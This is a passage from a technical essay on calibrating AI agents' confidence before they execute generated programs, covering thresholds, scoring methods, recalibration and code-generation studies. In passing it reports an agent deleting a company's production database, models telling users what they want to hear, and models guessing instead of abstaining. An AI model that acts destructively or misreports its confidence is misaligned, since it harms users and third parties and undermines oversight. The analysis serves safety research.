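The number should also be an accurate probability because users read it. A user who sees "95% sure" beside a list of meetings to delete doesn't know what cut-off the designer tuned, and will probably assume the list has a 95% chance of being right. Someone who had used the same assistant for months might learn that its "95% sure" answers are right only 70% of the time, but only if they found out about the mistakes. Song and colleagues note that clinicians can seldom check the SQL behind an answer and tend to trust a machine that sounds sure.

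### Several beliefs behind one action

Probabilities are also needed when a system has to combine several estimates, which happens more often than a single confidence score suggests. Deleting next week's meetings with Dana is right only if the user means this Dana, if the assistant has the right week, and if the command removes single meetings and not a whole series. If each belief has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the action is right with probability

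$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86.$$

At $L = 9$, each belief clears the 0.9 threshold, but the action doesn't, and running it loses about 0.43 on average. Each belief would need a probability of about 0.966 for the action to break even.

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, make the same calculation for voice assistants. A spoken command is safe to carry out only if the speaker was talking to the assistant, had the right to give the command and said what the assistant heard. A perfect transcript establishes only the last of these. On recorded audio, adding a separate step to weigh this kind of evidence before the assistant acted cut the share of overheard talk it acted on from 41% to 7–10%. The assistant still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming that users' answers to its questions cleared up any doubt.

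Independence is often a poor assumption. However the beliefs are related, the action can't be more probable than the least probable of them, as Latif and colleagues note, so its probability here is at most 0.95. It is at least 0.85, the value if no two of the beliefs are ever wrong together. If they always fail together, for example because the assistant has opened the wrong person's calendar, the probability is 0.95 and running the program gains 0.5. The right decision at $L = 9$ therefore depends on how the errors are related, which can't be determined from the three separate scores.

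Small errors in confidence also compound. Suppose an action depends on three independent beliefs. If the model's confidence in each is 0.95 but each is right only 90% of the time, the estimated probability that all three are right is 0.86, while the true probability is 0.73. Errors compound in a similar way when an agent takes many steps.

A model can rank its beliefs correctly by probability and still misrank the actions that depend on them. Suppose one program depends on two independent beliefs, each with a 0.90 probability of being true, and another depends on two independent beliefs with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80. The first program is slightly more likely to be right, at 0.81 against 0.79. If the model reports 0.92 instead of 0.90 and 0.90 instead of 0.80, but reports 0.99 correctly, the beliefs stay in the same order. However, the products become 0.85 and 0.89, so the model ranks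 the second program higher.

### A calibrated number that is no help

The opposite objection is that calibration is too easy to achieve. The row with a score of 0.70 for every program has no calibration error, but a system that uses those identical scores can only run every program or none.

Calibration still helps, because it leads the system to the better of those two policies. With a score of 0.70 for every program, the system runs everything at $L = 1$ and gains 40, and it runs nothing at $L = 3$ or $L = 9$, where running everything would lose 20 or 200. With any calibrated score, each group of programs that the system runs is worth running on average, so the total can't be worse than running everything or running nothing. The uncalibrated scores in the table don't have this guarantee.

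The gain of 10 at $L = 3$ exists only because the score discriminates, giving 0.80 to a better group of programs and 0.60 to a worse one. A score that separated correct from incorrect programs perfectly would gain 70 at any $L$. After recalibration, the high scores of Song and colleagues' hospital agent could be trusted, but only about 4% of the answers in a fresh test scored 0.8 or more, so the calibrated score could stop wrong answers without supplying many right ones.

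Even when scores are calibrated, actions with the same score can also have different chances of being right. Suppose 92% of the deletions that an assistant scores at 0.92 are right, but deletions of single meetings are always right and deletions from repeating meetings are right 84% of the time. With equal numbers of each and $L = 9$, running them all gains an average of 0.2 per request. Running only the single-meeting deletions would gain 0.5 per request, because each deletion from a repeating meeting loses 0.6 on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation within a score *grouping loss*, and neither recalibrating the score nor moving the cut-off removes it. The system has to use other information to tell the deletions apart, such as whether the meeting repeats.

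Average calibration can hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred what models believed about their own accuracy from how often the models passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its average accuracy of 78%. But across groups of similar cases, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A single calibration figure for "code" or "calendar requests" could hide similar errors.

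### Choosing L

All of this takes $L$ as given, as Chow did. He allowed the losses to be in dollars or another unit of value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave the values to an expert and call setting them "a task in itself".

A rough estimate of $L$ isn't hard to make for a calendar. If a correct deletion saves the user half a minute and a wrong one takes ten minutes to discover and fix, $L$ is 20 and the threshold is about 0.95. If a wrong deletion actually takes twenty minutes, the threshold should have been about 0.98, but the error affects only programs whose probability of being correct is between those two thresholds. A rough $L$ is therefore good enough for most requests.

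Rare disasters are harder to allow for. $L$ has to be the average loss over everything a wrong run might do, and that average can be far from the typical loss. If 99 wrong deletions in 100 each cause a loss of 1 and the other causes a loss of 10,000, $L$ is about 101 and the threshold is about 0.99. A designer who had seen only typical mistakes would set it at 0.5. The average should also include harm to people other than the user. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, some of the harm fell on customers of the rental companies, who had no say in what the agent was allowed to do.

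The formula can also be applied in reverse to check existing thresholds. A threshold of $t$ implies a loss of $t/(1-t)$, so a company that lets an agent delete storage volumes at a threshold of 0.99 is treating the harm of one wrong deletion as no greater than the benefit of 99 correct ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating $t$ and this penalty in the instructions of tests for language models. It describes penalties based on real harm as impractical because they depend on the problem, the application and the users. That is a fair point about a general test, but a company that connects an agent to its own database knows much more about all three.

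People don't agree on how large a loss to assign to some harms, such as a leaked medical record or an injury. A system can instead limit the probability of such harms directly. Wang and colleagues' system for remembered facts goes ahead only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a serious loss is also below a fixed limit. People may find it easier to agree on "no more than one chance in a thousand" than on the size of the loss, although the limit still implicitly assigns a value to the harm. The limit also makes calibration more important, because a limit of 0.001 may not keep the risk that low if the probabilities are wrong.

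A system can also withhold a fixed share of programs from execution. Chow's 1957 paper includes this version, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops a method that limits rejection rates when nobody knows how harmful each type of error is. A fixed share requires only a good ranking of the programs, not a numerical estimate of harm. But the system withholds the same share of a bad batch as of a good one, so nothing limits how many of the executed programs are wrong. Latif and colleagues observe that people can often describe harm only in words, such as "hard to undo", and use rules with low, medium and high levels of risk instead of a number.

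However $L$ is chosen, the probability must be compared with the threshold, and language models have done this poorly in tests. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer trivia questions only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. When "I abstain" was offered as a reply, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered the share of abstentions, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability of being right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that frontier models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties.

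Reasoning helps models make this decision. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini initially made the choice with the lower expected loss 65% of the time, and this rose to 87% when it had more room to reason and was given the penalty for an error. Training may also help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the difficulty of training one model to follow any target a user states. A line of ordinary code makes the comparison correctly every time, but the result still depends on the probability it receives. In Moon's tests, a recalibration fitted to one set of questions did poorly on another.

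When $L$ is very large, it is hard to gather enough evidence that programs meet the threshold. To be 95% confident that programs above some score fail less than once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. At $L$ = 99,999 the threshold is 0.99999, and the tester needs about 300,000 runs. Failures as severe as deleting a production database are too rare at any company to measure their rate this precisely.

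## How a confidence score for a program is computed and corrected

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a program as it writes, but none of these is the probability that the whole program is correct. A system has to estimate that separately, and the estimate usually needs correcting against past results before it is reliable enough to compare with an execution threshold.

The estimate has six common sources. The costs in the table draw on two papers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 papers, and *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compares several kinds of score on questions about tables.

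| Source of the score | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Almost none |
| A number the model states | The model's text output | A few more words of output |
| The probability of "this program is correct" | The finished program and the model's probabilities | A second pass, which roughly doubles the cost |
| Agreement among samples | Several programs for one request and a way to compare them | Usually four or five times the cost of one program |
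| A second model as judge | The request and the program | One call to the second model |
| A trained classifier | Past runs of known correctness, and for internal states the model itself | Training, then very little per program |

### Token probabilities

A *token* is the unit of text that a model produces at each step, often part of a word. One model that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested builds the SQL keyword `SELECT` from three tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software records the probability of the chosen token.

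Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. If the flight query from the first section mistakenly starts with `SELECT flno FROM flight WHERE destination =`, the model will be almost certain that "Los Angeles" comes next, and it will be right, even though the query is already wrong. The error can show up only as a lower probability for `destination`, which the model chose over `origin`. An omission is harder to detect. If the Dana program leaves out the week, no token represents the missing condition, and any uncertainty shows up only where the model wrote `with_attendee` instead of `AND`.

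The system then has to turn many token probabilities into one score. Take a program of 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.40:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{19 \times 0.99 + 0.40}{20} \approx 0.96$$

$$\text{minimum} = 0.40 \qquad \text{product} = 0.99^{19} \times 0.40 \approx 0.33$$

At a threshold of 0.9, this program would run if scored by the mean, but not if scored by the product or the minimum. Adding 80 more tokens at 0.99 would raise the mean to 0.98 and lower the product to 0.15, even though the one doubtful token is unchanged. The minimum would stay at 0.40, but it doesn't reflect the number of doubtful tokens, so a program with five tokens at 0.40 gets the same score as a program with one.

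The product of a program's token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling freely, would write exactly that program. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this product as its score based on token probabilities. But several programs can be correct, and the product covers only one of them. If a model gives a probability of 0.45 to `x > 0 AND x < 5` and 0.45 to the same conditions in reverse order, each program scores 0.45, even though the model gives correct programs a total probability of 0.9.

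Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared the minimum and the mean on the SMCalFlow calendar requests. Their 2023 results are dated, since the largest of the three models had 770 million parameters, but they show how much the choice between minimum and mean can matter. The figures are ECE on a scale of 100, so 6.23 is 0.0623 on the scale used so far.

| Model (2023) | ECE with the minimum | ECE with the mean |
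|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 6.23 | 16.85 |
| T5-large | 8.29 | 18.01 |
| MISO | 5.57 | 5.49 |

With the mean, BART-large and T5-large were heavily overconfident, because many easy tokens kept the average high despite an occasional doubtful one. MISO's calibration was nearly the same with the mean as with the minimum, probably because MISO predicts the program as a graph of functions and values, so it has no brackets to predict and fewer easy tokens to raise the average. ECE measures only calibration, so the table doesn't show whether the minimum also ranks programs better.

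### Asking the model about its own program

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100%, along with the program. This works with any model, including those that return only text, but the scores tend to be high and vary little. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten answers per maths problem from each of three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. If a model's scores for programs cluster in this way, a threshold does little to separate correct programs from wrong ones.

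In Voss's tests, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but got 76.2% of the table questions right. Its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.81 on the same questions, so not every model has this weakness, though both models are now old. Models also generate a stated confidence the same way they generate other text, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such reports shift towards what the other party seems to want to hear.

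The system can also show the model its finished program, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability that the model gives to the answer "True" as the score, called *P(True)*. This gives a finer scale than the handful of round numbers a model tends to produce when asked for its confidence, but a model that misread the request the first time may well misread it again when checking. On TableBench, the harder of Voss's two sets of questions, the AUROC of *P(True)* ranged from 0.77 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.42, a higher score meant that the answer was slightly more likely to be wrong.

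### Comparing several attempts

A system can also run the same request several times, with some randomness, and see how often the model produces the same thing. The score is the share of samples in the largest group:

$$c = \frac{\text{number of samples in the largest group}}{N}$$

Suppose the assistant writes five programs for the Dana request. Three would delete the same three meetings and two would delete a different set, so the score is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the last two programs disagreed with each other. *Semantic entropy* takes the smaller groups into account. With $s_k$ as the share of samples in group $k$, Voss computes it as

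$$c = 1 - \frac{-\sum_k s_k \log_2 s_k}{\log_2 N},$$

which gives 0.58 for the three-two split and 0.41 when the last two programs disagree.

The system should group programs by what they do, since two differently written SQL queries can return the same rows. If both queries only read data, the system can run them and compare the results. It can't run five deletions to see whether they agree, but it can run the five searches and compare the lists of meetings. Lin and colleagues point out that, conversely, two identical calls can have different results if something has changed in between. Each kind of action therefore needs its own definition of "the same".

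Scores based on agreement between answers did best in Voss's comparison on TableBench. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 and were higher than those for the model's stated confidence and P(True) on all four models with results for both kinds of score. For one agreement score, Voss varied the input instead of the sampling, giving the model the same table in four file formats and counting how many answers matched. On the easier set of questions, accuracy was above 85% when all four matched and below 40% when fewer than three did.

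Five samples can produce only a few different scores, and unanimous agreement gives 1.0. That score is weak evidence that a deletion meets a required probability of 0.99. All five programs also come from one model, so if it consistently interprets "next week" as the next seven days, they will all select the same wrong meetings.

### A second model or a trained classifier

A second model, or judge, can read the request and the program and estimate the probability that the program is correct. It helps most when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Lin and colleagues note that agreement between agents is limited evidence if they share a base model or a source of information, because they may reproduce the same error. Judges also accept some wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes this in benchmarks that use language models for grading. A judge that sees only the text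 of a command cannot tell whether a storage volume is used only by the staging environment, so it needs permission to look that up.

A *classifier* learns from past runs that people have marked right or wrong. It can use the transcript of a run, including failed queries and repeated attempts, as the model that scored the hospital agent's answers in the previous section did. It can also use the model's internal states, the numbers inside the network as it writes, and researchers then call it a *probe*. A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step, but it requires direct access to the model, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

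The classifier can pick up patterns that the model's own score misses, but it depends on past runs that resemble the new ones. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found none that studied whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for actions in long tool-using tasks.

Several scores can be combined. In Voss's tests on Llama 3.3 70B, combining sampling with agreement across file formats raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82 and required about nine calls per question.

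### Why overconfidence is expected

Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it overconfident. The first stage of training, on large amounts of text, penalises the model more when it gave less probability to the token that came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a model with systematically inflated probabilities could reduce this penalty just by rescaling them, so training tends to remove the inflation. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage.

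Later training on a smaller set of examples can undo this. Once a model gets nearly all of its training examples right, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more certain of them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo and colleagues, reports this effect in an image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

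Even well-calibrated token probabilities don't combine into a calibrated score for a program. Training penalizes errors one token at a time, but a program is correct or incorrect as a whole. Most tokens are also easy to predict, since nearly every SQL query begins with `SELECT` and every open bracket has to close. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), only a tiny fraction of valid SQL queries is right for any given question. A model can therefore be very good at writing valid SQL, and assign high probabilities to its tokens, but be much worse at writing the query the user needs. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also found many brackets and other symbols among the tokens on which their 2023 models were most overconfident.

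Many current models then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt problems and are rewarded for correct answers. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way on maths problems. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence is too high, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward is greatest when the model puts all its probability on correct answers, and nothing in it discourages near-certainty. Near-certainty is harmless on the training problems, but the model remains almost as certain on new problems that it gets wrong. Any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the best strategy need not settle on a single answer, although Ma and colleagues argue that it must.

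Pass-or-fail grading adds to the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* finds this kind of grading in most of the popular benchmarks it examines, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. This grading explains why models guess, but not why they report high confidence. A model could guess and report a confidence of 0.01, but it would get no credit for reporting that number. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers, with little loss of performance in larger models.

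Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. One method gives the model

$$R = y - (c - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the best number to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. In theory, the model gains from being right more often and from being honest about how often it is right.

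When Wang and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-8B, it improved calibration but not discrimination. The model gets feedback only on the confidence scores it outputs, so if it almost never outputs 0.3, it gets almost no feedback on when 0.3 would have been a good score. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination, under five different reward methods, by first training the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence.

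Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the answer and the stated number separately instead. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was as high as with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their tests, the combined reward above gave 4.3% lower accuracy. The details of a reward matter because some rewards favour overconfidence and others underconfidence, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes.

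### Correcting the scores afterwards

Recalibration uses past results to fit a formula that turns the model's raw score $c$ into a better probability $q$, without changing the model. Two of the usual methods first convert the score into log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and then convert the result back into a probability with $\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

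$$q = \sigma(z/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence in high scores. In the original version for classifiers with many possible answers, $T$ divides the raw score of every answer before the network turns them into probabilities.

*Platt scaling* has two adjustable numbers, so it can also shift all the scores up or down:

$$q = \sigma(az + b).$$

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. It chooses the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimises

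$$\sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2.$$

The result is a staircase. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as sorting the scores into bins whose edges come from the data.

The 100 programs from the first section show the difference. In that set, 80% of the programs scored 0.95 and 60% of those scored 0.60 were correct. Each row uses the best fit to those results.

| Method | New score for 0.95 | New score for 0.60 |
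|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.06 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling can't correct the first group without making the second worse, because it pulls both towards 0.5. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling with a positive $a$ can correct it unless the designer first caps the score at, say, 0.999.

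More flexible methods can do worse than simpler ones because they can fit noise. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small samples. For one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%.

All three methods change the scores' values but, like any increasing rescaling, can't improve their order. Isotonic regression can tie some neighbouring scores, which may change AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two scores. In Voss's results for Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence, for example, recalibration cut ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05 and left AUROC at 0.518.

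Ranking correct programs above incorrect ones more reliably requires new information. When Voss added the size of the table and the complexity of the question to Platt scaling, AUROC rose to 0.619. With some scores, accuracy falls over part of the range as confidence rises. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found such dips in the token probabilities of their BART models and note that they are much harder to correct.

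The past results also have to resemble the requests the system will receive. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that Platt scaling and isotonic regression typically use an amount of data equal to 20–50% of the size of the training set, and that this much is often unavailable. A company may have thousands of checked calendar searches but only a few dozen checked deletions. If it recalibrates on all of them together, the searches will largely determine the score for a deletion.

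### How many results a high threshold needs

Suppose a tester checks $n$ programs that scored above some cut-off, and all of them are correct. If such programs were really correct with probability $r$, the chance of this clean record would be $r^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least $r$, the tester needs $r^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}.$$

| Reliability to support | Error-free programs needed |
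|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

The middle row gives the previous section's figure of about 300 runs. A single error among the 299 raises the requirement to 473 programs. The test is also hard to pass. Programs that are correct exactly 99% of the time would pass all 299 checks only one time in 20, and even programs that are correct 99.9% of the time would fail about one time in four.

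The test counts only programs that score above the cut-off. If 4% of requests produce such a program, as happened with the hospital agent at a cut-off of 0.8, the tester needs about 7,500 requests to collect 299 programs. Someone must also check each program accurately, because a checker who wrongly passes one bad program in 50 can hide the errors the test is meant to find.

Recalibration is also limited by the number of past results. If the 50 highest-scoring programs in those results were all correct, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to new programs with similar scores. But 50 successes show only that reliability is at least about 94%, at 95% confidence, which is too low for a deletion that requires 99%.

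The calculation also assumes that the programs are independent and that nothing changes afterwards. Three hundred requests to cancel the same weekly meeting are closer to one test than to 300. When the company switches to a new model, the count restarts at zero.

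## How well confidence tracks correctness in generated code

Language models are usually too confident in the code they write, and their confidence only weakly separates working programs from broken ones. The most detailed measurements come from small or old models, because researchers can inspect their token probabilities and internal states. Newer models do better on some tests, but few of those tests measure the probability a model assigns to a finished program.

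### Early results on single lines and short functions

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now old. The models wrote short Python functions, filled in missing lines in real projects and repaired one-line bugs. Of the filled-in lines with an average token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed the project's tests.

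As with parsers, the result depends on what counts as correct. About 33% of GPT-3.5's completed lines passed the tests, but only 24% were identical to the line the developers had written. About 7% of the identical lines failed because some tests depended on network conditions or the order they ran in. The unadjusted scores were well calibrated only for exact matches on completed lines. Predicting the developers' exact line is close to what a model learns in training, when it predicts text that somebody wrote.

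The average and the product of the token probabilities went wrong in opposite directions:

| GPT-3.5's task | Share passing the tests | ECE with the average | ECE with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (MBPP) | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Short functions (HumanEval) | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Missing lines (DyPyBench) | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| One-line repairs (Defects4J) | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 |

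The average is high on every task, so its error is largest where GPT-3.5 usually fails. The product is close to zero for a whole function, so its error on functions nearly equals the pass rate. These errors mostly reflect task difficulty and are little evidence of whether either score is higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones.

Platt scaling cut the average ECE over all models, tasks and scores from 0.32 to 0.03, which is less impressive than it sounds. When a score carries no information, the best Platt fit gives every program roughly the average pass rate, and ECE falls almost to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and use a *skill score* to detect it:

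$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

Here $r$ is the pass rate, and $r(1-r)$ is the Brier score from assigning every program a confidence of $r$. A skill of 0 means the confidence scores do no better than this baseline, and a skill of 1 means they are perfect.

Even a small skill can be useful. In the first section's example, the corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.60 have a skill of about 0.05, but using them at $L = 3$ gained 10, while using a uniform 0.70 gained nothing. Spiess and colleagues report that Germany's weather service treats a skill of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

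The best skill score after rescaling was 0.15, which GPT-3.5 reached in two settings. On HumanEval, its confidence was the product of its token probabilities. On filling in missing lines, GPT-3.5 judged its own completion after seeing five similar ones and whether each had passed. When the five examples were chosen at random, its confidence showed no skill.

The corrections did not always carry over to new tasks. They worked almost as well as before when transferred between the two sets of short functions. But Platt scaling fitted to the product on missing lines gave an ECE of 0.54 on functions, compared with 0.08 when fitted to the functions themselves. A product that is normal for a single line would be unusually high for a whole function.

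### Confident programs that fail

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied overconfidence in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They tested the models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have stronger tests than HumanEval and MBPP, and on BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks draw on 139 software libraries.

Each program received 17 scores. Some came from token probabilities, some from up to ten samples of the same task, and some from another language model that read the program and estimated whether it would pass. The table gives the best AUROC among the 17 scores.

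| Model | HumanEval+ pass rate | Best AUROC | MBPP+ pass rate | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.670 | 46.0% | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.632 | 66.1% | 0.696 |
| OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.640 | 71.2% | 0.660 |
| QwenCoder | 71.3% | 0.681 | 65.9% | 0.629 |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because nobody would know in advance which score to use. The score with the highest AUROC for QwenCoder on HumanEval+, 0.681, had an AUROC of only 0.506 for CodeLlama on the same tasks. HumanEval+ also has only 164 tasks, so a score with no predictive value would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05 by chance, and the luckiest of 17 such scores would differ by more. The judging model's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

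Rathnasuriya and Yang also computed six scores from the request alone, before the model had written any code. One of these reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, higher than any score computed from the finished program. Since there was no program to assess, it can only have measured how hard or unclear the task looked. Some of the discrimination in the table may also come from how hard or unclear the tasks looked. A system could use such a score to decide which requests to hand to a person, but not to choose between two programs for the same request.

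Average token confidence was above 0.9 for most programs, whether they passed or failed. CodeLlama's passing programs on HumanEval+ averaged 0.962 and its failing ones 0.956. In one example, CodeLlama had to compare every pair of elements in a list. One of its programs did so and passed, while another compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The two programs had similar average confidence. Each line of the failing program is ordinary Python, so token probabilities give little sign of the error.

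A few low-confidence tokens could have little effect on the average, as in the previous section's 20-token example, so the researchers also averaged only the least confident 10% of tokens in each program. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, this widened the gap between passing programs (0.703) and failing ones (0.651), but the two groups still overlapped heavily. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, the difference was not statistically significant.

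On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and QwenCoder were more confident in their failures than in their successes. None of the programs in either model's most confident 10% passed. If confidence had been unrelated to correctness, that 10% would have included seven or eight of CodeLlama's 75 passing programs and about nine of QwenCoder's 94, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For CodeLlama, none of the most confident quarter passed either. Running only the programs with the highest confidence would have yielded fewer passing programs than running the same number picked at random.

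The reversal may have occurred because some of QwenCoder's failures on BigCodeBench were cut-off or repetitive output, which a model can produce with near-certainty. QwenCoder passed only about a third as many BigCodeBench tasks as OpenCoder, though it did nearly as well on the other two benchmarks. If cut-off output is part of the cause, a simple check for incomplete programs might remove many of the most confident failures. DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder did not show the reversal, and keeping only their more confident programs modestly improved accuracy.

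On MBPP+, keeping only a model's most confident answers sometimes raised the pass rate substantially. CodeLlama's rose from 46% to 66% in its most confident tenth, and QwenCoder's rose from 66% to 80% in its most confident quarter, which is still below an execution threshold of 0.9. OpenCoder had the highest pass rate of the four models but gained nothing from selection, so when a model writes correct code more often, its confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to correctness.

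Mistakes in the test suites make any confidence score look worse than it is, but they would have to be very common to account for AUROCs this low. If tests mislabelled 10% of programs at random, in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong programs, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have an AUROC of 0.90. The tests would have to mislabel about a third of the programs to bring it down to 0.65.

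### Recalibration, retries and permission to abstain

Rathnasuriya and Yang then tried several remedies. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but predicting the 46% pass rate for every program would score about the same, so the skill was only 0.001. On BigCodeBench the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill was again about 0.001, which is another case of bucket collapse.

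The highest skill in these tests was 0.041, for QwenCoder on MBPP+, compared with 0.15 in the 2024 study. The choice of scores may explain some of the difference. Rathnasuriya and Yang recalibrated four scores based on the confidence or spread of token probabilities. They did not recalibrate the product of those probabilities, or the multi-sample scores that had the best AUROC on MBPP+ for three of the four models. Their result is strong evidence against the four scores they recalibrated, but weaker evidence against recalibration in general.

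*Instruction tuning* trains a model on examples of requests and good responses so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing text. It raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92. Confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so confidence distinguished passing programs from failing ones about as well as before. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUROC improved from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to 0.57. Instruction tuning can therefore also make a confidence threshold chosen earlier out of date.

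Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to succeed. The researchers generated 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks and ran them all. CodeLlama still had no passing program for roughly 90 tasks, and the best models had none for 45 to 50. On most tasks, a model either succeeded reliably or never succeeded. When some programs do pass, the system still has to identify them without the benchmark's tests.

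Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". In their published example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, OpenCoder wrote a program that checks for a *sum* of two squares. For instance, 3 is 4 − 1 but isn't the sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same tendency in the other models but give no rate, so it is unclear how often the instruction worked.

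The models' internal states may contain information that their token probabilities lack. In CodeLlama and QwenCoder, failing HumanEval+ programs had a higher *effective rank* in many middle and later layers, meaning that the model's internal activity was spread over more independent directions. Rathnasuriya and Yang call this exploratory and did not test whether it could predict failure in new programs. A difference in program length could also produce this pattern, because longer programs have more tokens, which can raise effective rank.

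### Scores and training designed for code

Confidence scores for generated code can exceed an AUROC of 0.70. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three scores for each program: how uncertain the model was about its tokens, how well the program does on tests that a model writes for it, and whether several pseudo-code outlines of the solution agree. The combination reached an average AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen3-14B, 0.79 for Devstral-Small and 0.77 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It outperformed each individual score on all four benchmarks.

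This combination puts 80% of the weight on the tests and the pseudo-code, which give information about what the program does. Generated tests suit a function that only computes something, since a system can run it in a sealed environment first. They are less suited to the Dana deletion, where the doubt is about which meetings the user meant.

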